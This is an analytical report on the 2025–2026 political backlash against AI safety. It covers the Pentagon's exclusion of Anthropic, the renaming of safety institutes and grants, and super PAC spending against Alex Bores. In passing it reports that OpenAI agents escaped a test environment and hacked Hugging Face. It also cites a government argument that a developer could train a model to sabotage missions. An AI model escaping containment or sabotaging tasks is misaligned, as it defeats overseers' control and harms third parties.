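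The exclusion also hurt other companies. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin about terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and said members had to work out whether Claude had helped write products they had already sold. A group of 38 people who work on AI warned that the orders would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers.

The attack also won Anthropic some unusual allies. Those who filed briefs for it in the D.C. Circuit included 149 former judges, retired military leaders, employees of OpenAI and Google, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute and a group of Catholic theologians. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed the only brief on the government's side. Many of Anthropic's supporters were defending free speech or predictable contracting, so a trade association that opposes blacklists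 may still lobby against the next safety bill Anthropic backs.

### Collin Burns and the directors of CAISI

In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, seems to have lost his job because of the dispute. He had been head of CAISI, the former AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced AI models, for about four days. He reportedly lost the post because of his ties to Anthropic.

One reasonable objection to his appointment is the conflict of interest. CAISI examines models from Anthropic and its competitors, so a lenient report on Claude or a harsh one on a rival would have looked suspicious under a director who had just worked for Anthropic. If he still owned shares in the company, the conflict would also have been financial. Officials usually handle such conflicts by selling the shares and staying out of decisions about a recent employer. That works well enough for a junior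 scientist, but a director who can't discuss one of the leading developers has to delegate much of the job.

The timing weakens this explanation. Burns's work for Anthropic was obvious when officials chose him, and it had not changed four days later. Either nobody thought about the conflict before he started, which is possible in a hurried appointment, or somebody with influence objected to Anthropic in particular. The second seems more likely because the Pentagon was fighting the company in two courts that month, but the evidence doesn't rule out the first. It would help to know whether the administration would have accepted a researcher from OpenAI or Google on the same terms.

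Burns's successor resigned in July. It is unclear whether the resignation was related to Anthropic. Still, CAISI lost two heads in about three months, while the models it was supposed to test were improving quickly. Few people know how to test such models, and many of them work for the companies that build them. If a past job at Anthropic disqualifies a candidate, CAISI will have fewer qualified people to choose from, and some of those left may not want to give up a well-paid position for one they might lose within a week.

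### Contract dispute, backlash or bad temper

Anthropic would probably have lost its Pentagon work even if nobody in the government had disliked it. Hegseth's January memorandum applied to every supplier of AI, and a company that rejects a buyer's standard terms usually loses the sale. The government rightly stressed that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and that the orders came only after it refused the clause. The Pentagon signed its largest agreement with Anthropic in July 2025, when the company's views on AI risk were already well known. OpenAI, which had also warned Congress about advanced AI, announced its own Pentagon deal on the day Anthropic was expelled.

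Lin thought the government had undermined this argument. Its lawyers had said that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed, and she took this to mean that accepting the clause would not have prevented the designation. But Hegseth had told Anthropic to accept the clause or face designation, which implies that acceptance would have been enough in February. When the lawyers made their claim later, they seem to have been defending his decision more than explaining how he made it.

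But a dispute over a clause can't explain the rest of what happened. A buyer that disagrees with a supplier about terms normally stops buying, without also telling the housing finance regulator to stop or forbidding thousands of other companies to deal with the supplier. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and the breadth of the orders is the best evidence for this. So Anthropic lost the Pentagon work mostly because it refused the clause, but the attempt to cut it off from everybody else was mostly backlash.

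The government said it could not trust Anthropic. Michael first suggested that the company might disable Claude during a battle, but the government dropped this claim after Anthropic showed that it had no access to models in use. The government then argued that a future version might contain hidden flaws. Nobody can fully inspect how a large model works, so a buyer has to rely partly on the developer's good faith, and a developer that disapproves of a lawful mission has a motive to train its next model to do that mission badly. After Lin's ruling, AFPI's Joel Thayer made the related argument that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

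This is a sensible reason to prefer another supplier but weak evidence of sabotage, because the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model of its kind. Employees of a company that signed the clause could have the same moral objections and keep quiet about them. Under this argument, criticism also counts as proof of disloyalty. Lin asked the government's lawyer whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the lawyer declined to answer yes or no.

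Personal dislike probably made the dispute worse, but there is little sign that it started it. On February 27, Amodei wrote an angry memo to his staff that accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of "straight up lies". The press published it only on March 4, after Hegseth had signed the designation, so the memo can't have been a cause. The man who negotiated most closely with Amodei was still hopeful of a deal that same morning.

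This was less clearly backlash against the campaign for AI safety laws. In the same memo, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic for supporting AI regulation, among other things, but he was an interested party writing on a difficult day. The D.C. Circuit rejected that explanation. Lin made a narrower finding, about Anthropic's public criticism of how the military wanted to use AI. Hegseth's sneer at effective altruism shows that he associated the company with the wider movement. But the case documents contain no evidence that Anthropic would have kept its contract by opposing SB 53, or that a company with no interest in legislation could have refused the clause safely.

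### Which kinds of access returned

The White House was talking to Anthropic again within two months. On April 7 the company announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic offered it first to selected organisations for defensive work. The company had already briefed senior officials at several agencies. Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17 for what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" discussions. Around the same time, according to news reports that Lin cited, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

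In April, just after the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the exclusion, the National Security Agency was reported to be adopting Anthropic's newest model. The agency is part of the Defense Department, which had declared Anthropic a security risk in March. The phase-out period may have made the adoption legal. Either way, it suggests that officials who needed the model were less worried about sabotage than Hegseth had said he was.

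Lin's March order also helped improve relations between Anthropic and the government. It had already suspended Trump's ban, so civilian agencies could use Claude without defying the president's instructions. But the order only permitted them to use it, and officials did not resume talks until there was a model they urgently wanted, Mythos. A small research group or a campaigning nonprofit has nothing comparable to offer a government that has turned against it.

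Anthropic faced a new restriction in June, when export controls, which limit the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, led it to take models offline. Unlike the exclusion, this affected what the company could offer its other customers. The controls are poor evidence of a grudge, because governments usually restrict exports of technology they consider powerful, and a company can regain officials' attention for the same reason.

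David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, also left his post as the White House's lead adviser on AI. His departure removed a prominent critic from the government but did little to reverse the exclusion, which was Hegseth's decision. Michael was still at the Pentagon in September, but Amodei got his meeting with Trump late that month, at about the time the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic.

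Anthropic has not regained its military work. The Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered the company's products removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days, a period that would have ended around September 1. On September 11, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the last classified work still using Anthropic's products would soon move to other suppliers. By then the department was introducing competitors' models adapted for military use.

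This loss could easily outlast the lawsuit. If the full D.C. Circuit overturns the exclusion, Anthropic will regain the right to compete for Pentagon contracts but not the contracts themselves. By then its competitors will have trained the staff and passed the security tests, and the Pentagon can still insist on the clause that Anthropic refused. Contractors also have reasons to stay away. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that companies consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The law doesn't require this, but a contractor with a few military customers may find it cheaper to drop Claude everywhere than to prove that it didn't use Claude in its work for the Pentagon.

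## The removal of the word "safety" from institutes and research grants

CAISI, the agency that lost Collin Burns after about four days, had the word "safety" in its name until June 2025. Between February 2025 and May 2026, governments also dropped the word from the names of a British institute, an American research consortium and an international network of testing bodies. Changing a name does almost no harm by itself. The possible harm is that tests stop and researchers learn to avoid some subjects, and a new name can either hide such losses or help to prevent them.

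### The research agreement

NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, relies on outsiders for part of its AI research. In November 2023 it invited companies, universities and nonprofits to form a consortium for the new AI Safety Institute. Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement, in which the member promises expertise, data or products and NIST states the purpose of the joint work.

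The consortium's founding notice in the Federal Register (2023) centred its research on "safer, more trustworthy AI systems", and NIST opened membership to organisations "interested in AI safety". In March 2025 NIST issued a revised agreement. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*, a repost of a Wired article, reports that NIST deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". By October 2026 NIST had edited its invitation to new members again. The table compares the old and new wording.

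| Subject | First version, 2023 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| What members' models and data should help to enable | "safe and trustworthy AI" | "super intelligence systems development" (October 2026) |
| Skills wanted | Included AI safety, responsible AI, AI fairness and red-teaming | None of these, but "security vulnerabilities" (October 2026) |
| Bias | Identify bias and discrimination in what models produce | Reduce "ideological bias" (March 2025) |
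| Fake content | Develop tools to label it and trace its origin | No mention (March 2025) |

(Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. The odd phrase "super intelligence" comes from a presidential order of September 2026.)

Some of these edits changed only the label. A chemist can run the same test of whether a model will help someone make a nerve agent, whether NIST calls the work safety or security. The edit on bias also changed what researchers were meant to look for. Someone studying discrimination might send a model pairs of job applications that are identical except for the names and compare the scores. The phrase "ideological bias" comes from an order Trump signed in January 2025, which called for AI free from "engineered social agendas". An official could describe the correction recommended by the job application study as one of those agendas. Genevieve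 Smith (2025), writing in Tech Policy Press, called the change short-sighted and treated bias as a scientific matter, not an ideological one.

A university that joins a consortium has to decide which staff to send, and specialists in fairness had less reason to volunteer after March 2025. NIST did not, however, forbid anyone to study fairness or deepfakes.

### The job cuts that mostly missed the institute

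A few weeks before NIST revised the agreement, the institute had seemed likely to disappear. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, describes reports of February 19 that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The administration planned to dismiss people still on probation, which usually covers the first year in a federal job. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because it was little more than a year old, and Meyer thought the cuts might end it.

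These forecasts turned out to be wrong for the institute. Later that spring, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that it had survived, "narrowly dodging major DOGE cuts". DOGE was Elon Musk's cost-cutting team. The institute may still have lost people. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure two weeks before the earlier reports, and staff who expected dismissal had good reason to take jobs at AI companies, though it is unclear how many did.

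The plan is also poor evidence of a backlash against AI safety. The same rule threatened the NIST office that was subsidizing semiconductor manufacturers, because that office was also new. Dismissing the newest employees does the most damage to the previous president's latest projects, regardless of what the current president thinks of them. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, warned that the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks from AI. He may have been right about the stakes, but that doesn't make AI safety the reason for the cuts.

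### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

According to Axios, officials originally planned to call the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, and an early draft of the announcement gave it largely the same responsibilities as before. So at least some people in the administration were willing to keep "safety" in the name until shortly before the change. No public account explains why it was removed.

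Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave a general reason for the change on June 3, 2025, in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He said that people had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had never had the power to limit them, because its standards were voluntary and developers let it test their models by agreement. Lutnick also promised that AI systems would remain secure "to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece published by Harvard's Kennedy School, found the two statements somewhat contradictory and thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation.

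The list of duties beneath Lutnick's remarks describes CAISI's work better than the remarks do. CAISI would still sign voluntary agreements with developers, write guidelines and lead unclassified tests of dangerous capabilities. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) also described guidance, testing and evaluation as continuing. The department added two duties that fit a trade ministry better than a laboratory. CAISI was to examine foreign AI systems for back doors and "malign foreign influence", and to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

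The department also told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". How much this covers depends on how officials interpret "demonstrable". A tester can demonstrate today that a model explains how to break into a server, but it is much harder to demonstrate that a future model might deceive its testers or resist being switched off. Those possibilities worried many of the people who had wanted an AI safety institute. On a strict reading, work on them would have to wait until something had gone wrong. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, so even a strict reading would now have to include escape from a test as a demonstrable risk.

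CAISI's publications changed roughly as its new duties would suggest. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published tests of two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025 CAISI published a test of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. When testers used a common trick to get around the models' safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. This was safety testing in the ordinary sense, but an administration competing with China would also be glad to publish the result. A test that embarrassed an American company would be better evidence of CAISI's independence. CAISI kept its agreements with American developers, but the public can't learn much from tests that stay private.

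### The consortium's new terms

The consortium kept its old name for almost another year. On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and said it would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption. All members, more than 280 organisations at the last count, had to sign an amendment accepting the changes, but they did not have to reapply.

It is hard to say what work the new terms displaced. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements, and that this was the first news of it in some time. The best evidence of a loss comes from NIST itself. It said it was "restarting" the group on chemical and biological security, so that group must have stopped. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, of July 2026, also said that it expected the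 consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August. Chemical and biological weapons were among the risks Lutnick had told CAISI to concentrate on, and few people in either party object to studying them. If the consortium's specialists on those weapons were idle for a year or more, the delay probably did more harm than the deletion of any word. It is unclear whether the political dispute caused the delay or only the usual disorder after a change of government.

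The new programme covers more work on risk than its name might suggest. One of its six groups supports NIST's work on assessing the risks and impacts of AI. Another, called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, will study misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning in language models. NIST will run it with IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, so that intelligence analysts can use the models with confidence. Work on bias and misinformation, which seemed to be out of favour in March 2025, therefore came back once it had users the administration valued. But the work is narrower than before, and finding out whether a model misleads an analyst reveals little about whether it treats applicants for a flat or a loan fairly.

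NIST has also limited what members may say. The amended agreement allows them one approved description of the consortium, in which its purpose is to promote "innovative and secure" AI. They may repost NIST's own announcements, but "any further public statements should not be made", and they must send draft opinion articles to NIST for clearance. An AI safety nonprofit could therefore belong to the consortium and be unable to tell its donors, in its own words, that it was there to work on safety. NIST has good reason to stop its 280 partners from using its name in advertisements, and the approved text also states that NIST doesn't endorse products. But that doesn't explain why NIST wants to see opinion articles in advance. It is not public whether any member has refused to sign because of these terms.

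### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain acted before the United States, renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Meyer reports that the government also said the institute would no longer work on societal issues such as bias and AI-driven disinformation. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change". These statements are hard to reconcile unless the institute was already doing little on those subjects. That is possible, since it was best known for testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or weapons.

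American politics may explain why Britain dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name. Domestic backlash can't, because Britain had no law like SB 1047, no super PAC fighting one, and a Labour government that had nothing against the word when it took office. The change came days after a summit in Paris where Vice President JD Vance called for less regulation of AI and Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the closing declaration. A British minister who wanted American companies to keep sharing their models before release had an obvious motive to choose a word that the American government liked. Kyle may have had that motive and also believed that a small institute does better with fewer subjects.

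The institute lost little besides the dropped subjects. Its work on whether people could lose control of advanced AI continued after the change, and its budget for outside research grew.

### Summits and the network of institutes

Hosts of the international AI summits began dropping "safety" from their titles before the Trump administration took office, so the administration can't be blamed for every removal. Britain called the first meeting, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the AI Safety Summit. South Korea called the next, in May 2024, the AI Seoul Summit. France had settled on "AI Action Summit" for Paris well before the American election in November 2024, and India held an AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Each host chose a title that suited its interests. France wanted investment in its AI companies, and India wanted to discuss what AI could do for poorer countries.

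The titles also reflected a change in the agenda. The Bletchley meeting was about the dangers of the most capable models, and by Paris those dangers were one topic among many. According to Axios, the American institute was left out of the Paris meeting. A change in a summit's agenda can reduce the attention governments give to these dangers even if no rule is repealed, because ministers prepare for the subjects on the programme and tend to neglect the rest.

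Nine countries and the European Union launched a network of government testing bodies in San Francisco in November 2024, called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By then its two leading members no longer had "safety" in their names, so the old title had become inaccurate and awkward. The new name describes the members' main activity when they meet, which is comparing testing methods. It leaves out the reason for testing, but the members kept meeting, and the American government, which had just removed "safety" from the name of its own institute, stayed in the network.

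### Grants

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic computer science research at American universities, opened a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures contributed some of the money. NSF announced $10.9 million in awards that autumn. The last scheduled application deadline was in January 2024, a year before Trump returned to office. Backlash could therefore have harmed the programme only by preventing its renewal, and it is unclear whether NSF ever intended to renew it.

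NSF treated other subjects much more harshly. In April 2025 it said it would no longer support research on combating misinformation and disinformation that could be used to restrict protected speech. It then terminated more than a thousand grants, many connected with diversity or misinformation. NIST cut nearly the same subjects from its agreement, and Britain told its institute not to work on them. Most of the scientists who lost NSF grants had never been involved in a dispute over AI safety. They had worked on subjects that Republicans associated with censorship or diversity programmes, and Lutnick used the word "censorship" when he renamed the institute. By the comparison test, a wider campaign therefore explains the loss of those subjects better than the fight over AI rules does.

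In 2023 Deborah Raji feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from biased systems and misinformation. In 2025 governments dropped those subjects but kept testing models for help with biological weapons, the kind of catastrophic risk that worried the people Raji was criticising. The word "safety" had covered both groups of researchers, and the damage fell mainly on those studying bias and misinformation, who had less to do with laws such as SB 1047.

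British grants shifted in the same way, with more money behind them. In October 2024 the government opened the Systemic AI Safety Grants scheme, which it hoped would address problems including deepfakes and misinformation. In July 2025 the renamed institute launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what their developers intend and keeping them under human control. The project began with £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, some of it from OpenAI, and had chosen 60 projects. After Britain dropped the word "safety", it became a better source of grants for researchers who study loss of control.

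American researchers who want to keep their funding can reword a proposal, as scientists in other fields did after earlier political attacks. Counting the word "safety" in NSF award abstracts would not alone show whether they had also changed their research. A project to make a warehouse robot obey stop commands could be described as work on safety, security, reliability or assurance. If "safety" became rarer and the other three words became more common by the same amount, researchers would probably have changed only the label. A fall in all four would suggest that they had moved to other subjects. But the total also depends on NSF's budget, so someone would still have to compare what the same scientists proposed before and after 2025.

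### Protection or narrowing

In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie gave the hopeful reading on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favours AI rules. MacKenzie called CAISI a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties. The group had warned in February that cuts at NIST would be "a gift to China", so it had reason to be relieved that the institute still existed. It also had to keep working with the Commerce Department, so it had little to gain by calling the decision a defeat.

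The new name can't have saved the institute from the job cuts, because the institute escaped them before it was renamed. But the change may have made the office harder to attack later. An official who wanted to close an AI Safety Institute could present it as a leftover from the Biden administration, while it is more awkward to close a Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that the president's own commerce secretary announced. CAISI still existed in 2026, when the administration again needed people who could test models.

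The evidence that the work has narrowed is strongest for fairness, discrimination and deepfakes, where officials removed the subject along with the word, and weak for catastrophic misuse. It is hardest to judge for the risk of losing control of AI systems, because Britain has spent more on that risk while the Commerce Department didn't mention it among CAISI's duties. Young researchers also read lists of duties like this one when choosing a subject, and may conclude that cybersecurity is a safer career.

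### "Super Intelligence" and the return of official concern

Officials began to worry about AI again in 2026, but mostly without using the word "safety". In June Trump signed an order titled *PROMOTING ADVANCED ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE INNOVATION AND SECURITY*, in which he praised his administration for "slashing" constraints on developers and then acknowledged that advanced AI raised "new national security considerations". The accord that he and the heads of the leading AI companies signed on September 29 is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Most reporters, including Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, called it a safety plan, but the White House had left the word out of the title.

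The contents of an agreement matter more than whether its title includes the word "safety". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent auditor to check them and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' findings. The signers added that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. The steps are voluntary, and Trump could describe them only as "morally binding". Still, independent audits go beyond what SB 53 requires, and safety campaigners in 2023 would have been pleased to get them.

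On the same day, Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). He called anyone who still used the old term "the enemy". The order gives Super Intelligence the same definition that artificial intelligence already has in federal law. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations for goals that people set, so the new term also covers software that recommends films.

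The order is pure relabeling, and it shows how little a label can matter. NIST last edited its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the order, and the page still describes research, testing, guidelines and standards. Giella found that agencies had mostly complied but not thoroughly. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects in the announcement still had "AI" in their descriptions. The order also doesn't look like backlash against AI safety, since this administration has renamed the Gulf of Mexico and the Defense Department too. It might well have renamed an institute it inherited from Biden even if nobody had campaigned against SB 1047.

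The new term could still cause trouble for safety advocates. In AI research, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses people in almost every field, and many advocates fear it more than any other technology. NIST's consortium now invites members to help "promote the development of super intelligence", which would be an alarming goal for a standards agency if the words had their usual meaning. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a ban on superintelligence. Under the definition in Trump's order, such a ban would cover even spam filters, so anyone drafting a bill has to write a separate definition and explain why it differs from the government's. Representative Ted Lieu of California said Congress would reserve "SI" for models at or near superintelligence in the usual sense, and Governor Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

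On December 4, Trump sounded a little worried about his own term. "Sometimes it might be too super," he said. "We have to be a little bit careful with that."

Some of the changes made in 2025 and 2026 would be easier to undo than others. No statute fixes CAISI's name, so a later commerce secretary could restore the old one with another press release. Reversing the consortium's changes would take longer, because NIST tied its new purpose to the administration's AI Action Plan and wrote it into agreements with individual members. A future director would have to send each member another amendment to restore the 2023 wording. There is little reason to do that for one word, and the members who would care most, the specialists in fairness and deepfakes, may have left by then.

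## The super PAC campaign against Alex Bores

An AI safety law needs a legislator willing to sponsor it. In November 2025, Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, announced that it would try to keep one such sponsor, Alex Bores, out of Congress. Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed that December. He was running for the Manhattan seat of retiring congressman Jerry Nadler.

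### How one defeat can deter many legislators

A super PAC can't attack everyone who supports a law it dislikes. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. The roughly $100 million it started with would have paid for about twelve such campaigns, and the United States has 535 members of Congress and more than 7,000 state legislators. The spending has much more effect if it also frightens people the group would never have attacked. A state legislator who hopes to reach Congress has dozens of subjects to choose from, and even a small risk of facing $8 million of hostile advertising may be a reason to work on housing instead of AI. For this to happen, legislators have to believe both that the group will attack and that its attacks work.

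NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* reports that Leading the Future modeled itself on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that helped to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Crypto groups spent about $40 million on that race. The technology writer Molly White (2026) recounts in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake claimed credit almost immediately. Donald Trump carried Ohio easily that year, so Brown might have lost anyway, but few politicians wanted to risk becoming a target themselves. Congress then passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar.

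Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). Other large donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The exact amount the group has raised is unclear. In April 2026 it announced a total of more than $140 million, including affiliated groups (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026), but two months later Politico put the super PACs' total at just over $75 million. The larger figure probably includes pledges or money for affiliates that don't report to election officials.

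Leading the Future says it supports AI regulation, provided Congress writes it. It opposed Bores's original bill but accepted the final RAISE Act after Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that the group kept spending against Bores anyway, largely because he had wanted the stricter version. Since the spending could no longer change the law, it could only keep a well-informed opponent out of Congress and warn other legislators. The group had openly promised to oppose politicians like him "in states across the country".

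Backlash clearly caused the attack on Bores, but it is much less clear that the attack caused his defeat. Many other losses in AI policy can't be clearly attributed to backlash.

### The primary of June 23, 2026

Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, won the Democratic primary with 39% of the vote to about 35% for Bores. The district is so Democratic that the primary effectively decides who goes to Congress. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reports that AI safety super PACs spent $19 million supporting Bores and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Much of this money came after early June, when Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* had counted only $5.5 million for him and $4.2 million against him.

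Election filings support the final totals. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, calculated from them that the AI and crypto industries had spent $105.6 million on three races. Ohio's Senate race accounted for $64.2 million of that. Nebraska's accounted for about $14.1 million, based on figures in White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. That leaves about $27.3 million for the Manhattan primary, very close to Rogelberg's total. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, gives a lower figure of $21.3 million, also from filings, but he counted only spending by Leading the Future and its main rival, Public First.

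Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to counter Leading the Future. Subtracting Leading the Future's share from Sledge's figure leaves about $13 million for Public First, although other estimates range from $12 million to $15 million. The rest of the support for Bores came from smaller groups. The best funded was You Can Push Back, to which Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged about $3.5 million.

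These sums cannot show that Leading the Future defeated Bores. Bores's supporters outspent the super PAC by more than two to one, and Lasher had other advantages. Nadler and Hochul endorsed him, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent $10 million supporting him. In February, City & State (2026) found that Lasher had received a larger share of his donations from the district than any of the other three main candidates had. Rogelberg adds that people had expected Lasher to win.

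If two in every hundred voters had switched from Lasher to Bores, the candidates would have roughly tied. Eight million dollars of attack ads could plausibly have moved that many people, as could many other factors. But the attacks also brought Bores money and attention, so their net effect on the result can't be known for certain.

Polling doesn't settle the matter either. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a nonprofit OpenAI had subpoenaed, said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. By March, after nearly $2 million of attack advertising, a poll put him narrowly in the lead with 20% (Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*). Both claims come from Bores's side, since Public First's nonprofit arm supplied the poll. Little-known candidates also tend to gain support as a campaign goes on, whether or not a well-funded group attacks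 them.

If the campaign's aim was to get a congressman who would leave AI companies alone, it failed. Lasher, who won, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supported a moratorium on new data centres. On election night he told the two big AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". Dean Ball, a former Trump White House AI adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it was not crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores.

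### What the defeat cost supporters of AI safety

Bores's defeat hurt Carson's side less than it might have. *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) quotes Carson as saying, a week before the vote, that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that Carson's side would "win either way". Carson had an obvious reason to prepare his donors for a defeat, but Lasher's record supports what he said. Congress still lost a potential specialist. Bores is a former computer engineer who had already negotiated an AI safety law, and a new member who votes the same way may not have the knowledge or interest to write the next one.

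The money was a larger loss. The donors' $19 million was about an eighth of what Coefficient Giving granted for technical AI safety research in 2025. They might not have funded research instead, and some gave only because of the attack. Larsen said his decision "resulted directly" from threats to make examples of candidates. Still, the donors outspent the other side by more than two to one and did not win. If Leading the Future could provoke that response in any race it chose, it could drain its opponents' funds while spending less than half as much.

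Bores also became known mainly for AI regulation, the centrepiece of his advertisements and interviews. NOTUS found this focus unusual among candidates in 2026. It was partly his own choice, but it is difficult for a candidate to talk about much else when a group promises millions of dollars to stop him because of his AI bill. Rogelberg cites a survey by Blue Rose Research in which AI rose faster than any other issue in importance to voters but still ranked only 29th out of 39. A candidate can therefore agree with most voters about AI and still lose over issues they care about more, such as rent.

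The complaint that Bores was Anthropic's candidate may have done the most lasting damage. Leading the Future called him the only candidate in the race who was bought and paid for. Jack Schlossberg, who came third, told Bores in a debate that he was in the middle of a "civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic", and Lasher said that no big AI company was backing his own campaign. Democratic voters could accept this version of the regulatory capture charge, and it came from rivals who also wanted strict rules.

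The charge had some basis. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of Carson's network. The company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while large sums went to opponents of regulation, according to an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026). It barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections, but such a restriction has a limited effect when a group has other income. Carson said he had raised $30 million from other organisations before Anthropic's gift. If Anthropic's money pays for public education that those donors would otherwise have funded, more of their money is available for campaigns. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to the super PAC supporting Bores in the second quarter of 2026.

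Even so, it is too simple to say that Anthropic spent millions on Bores. Public First Action doesn't publish a list of its donors, so outsiders can't calculate Anthropic's share, and Carson says employees of OpenAI and Google have given too. Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network. Transformer found that Anthropic employees had donated $186,000 directly to Bores's campaign and OpenAI employees $57,500, which fits badly with the idea of a war between two companies. Carson preferred to call it a fight between "two philosophical movements", each with wealthy supporters, though a voter who saw only the advertisements would have had trouble telling that from a fight between companies.

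However, the attacks also made Bores much better known. Carson said AI had turned him into "a national star". Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores telling Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". After the primary, Carson called the result a tactical defeat and a strategic victory because it had shown how much money supporters of AI safety could raise. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, replied that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed". His criticism of Carson is fair, but Leading the Future did not celebrate either. In its election-night statement, the super PAC praised "strong and smart guardrails" for AI and did not mention Bores.

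### The November elections

After the primary, Leading the Future became more cautious. By Sledge's count, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. He quotes campaign finance experts who think the groups had realised how unpopular AI was becoming. This is plausible, since voters later rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, but the crypto super PAC Fairshake also spread money among safe candidates when crypto's reputation was better. Sam Altman, whose company's president was among the largest donors, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

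Democrats won control of Congress on November 3, as Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. White calculated that the crypto and AI industries had together spent about $250 million on the elections, including the primaries. Twelve competitive races had results by the next morning, and the side the industries backed had lost nine of them. The industries had spent $74.7 million supporting the losers of those twelve races and $28.3 million supporting the winners.

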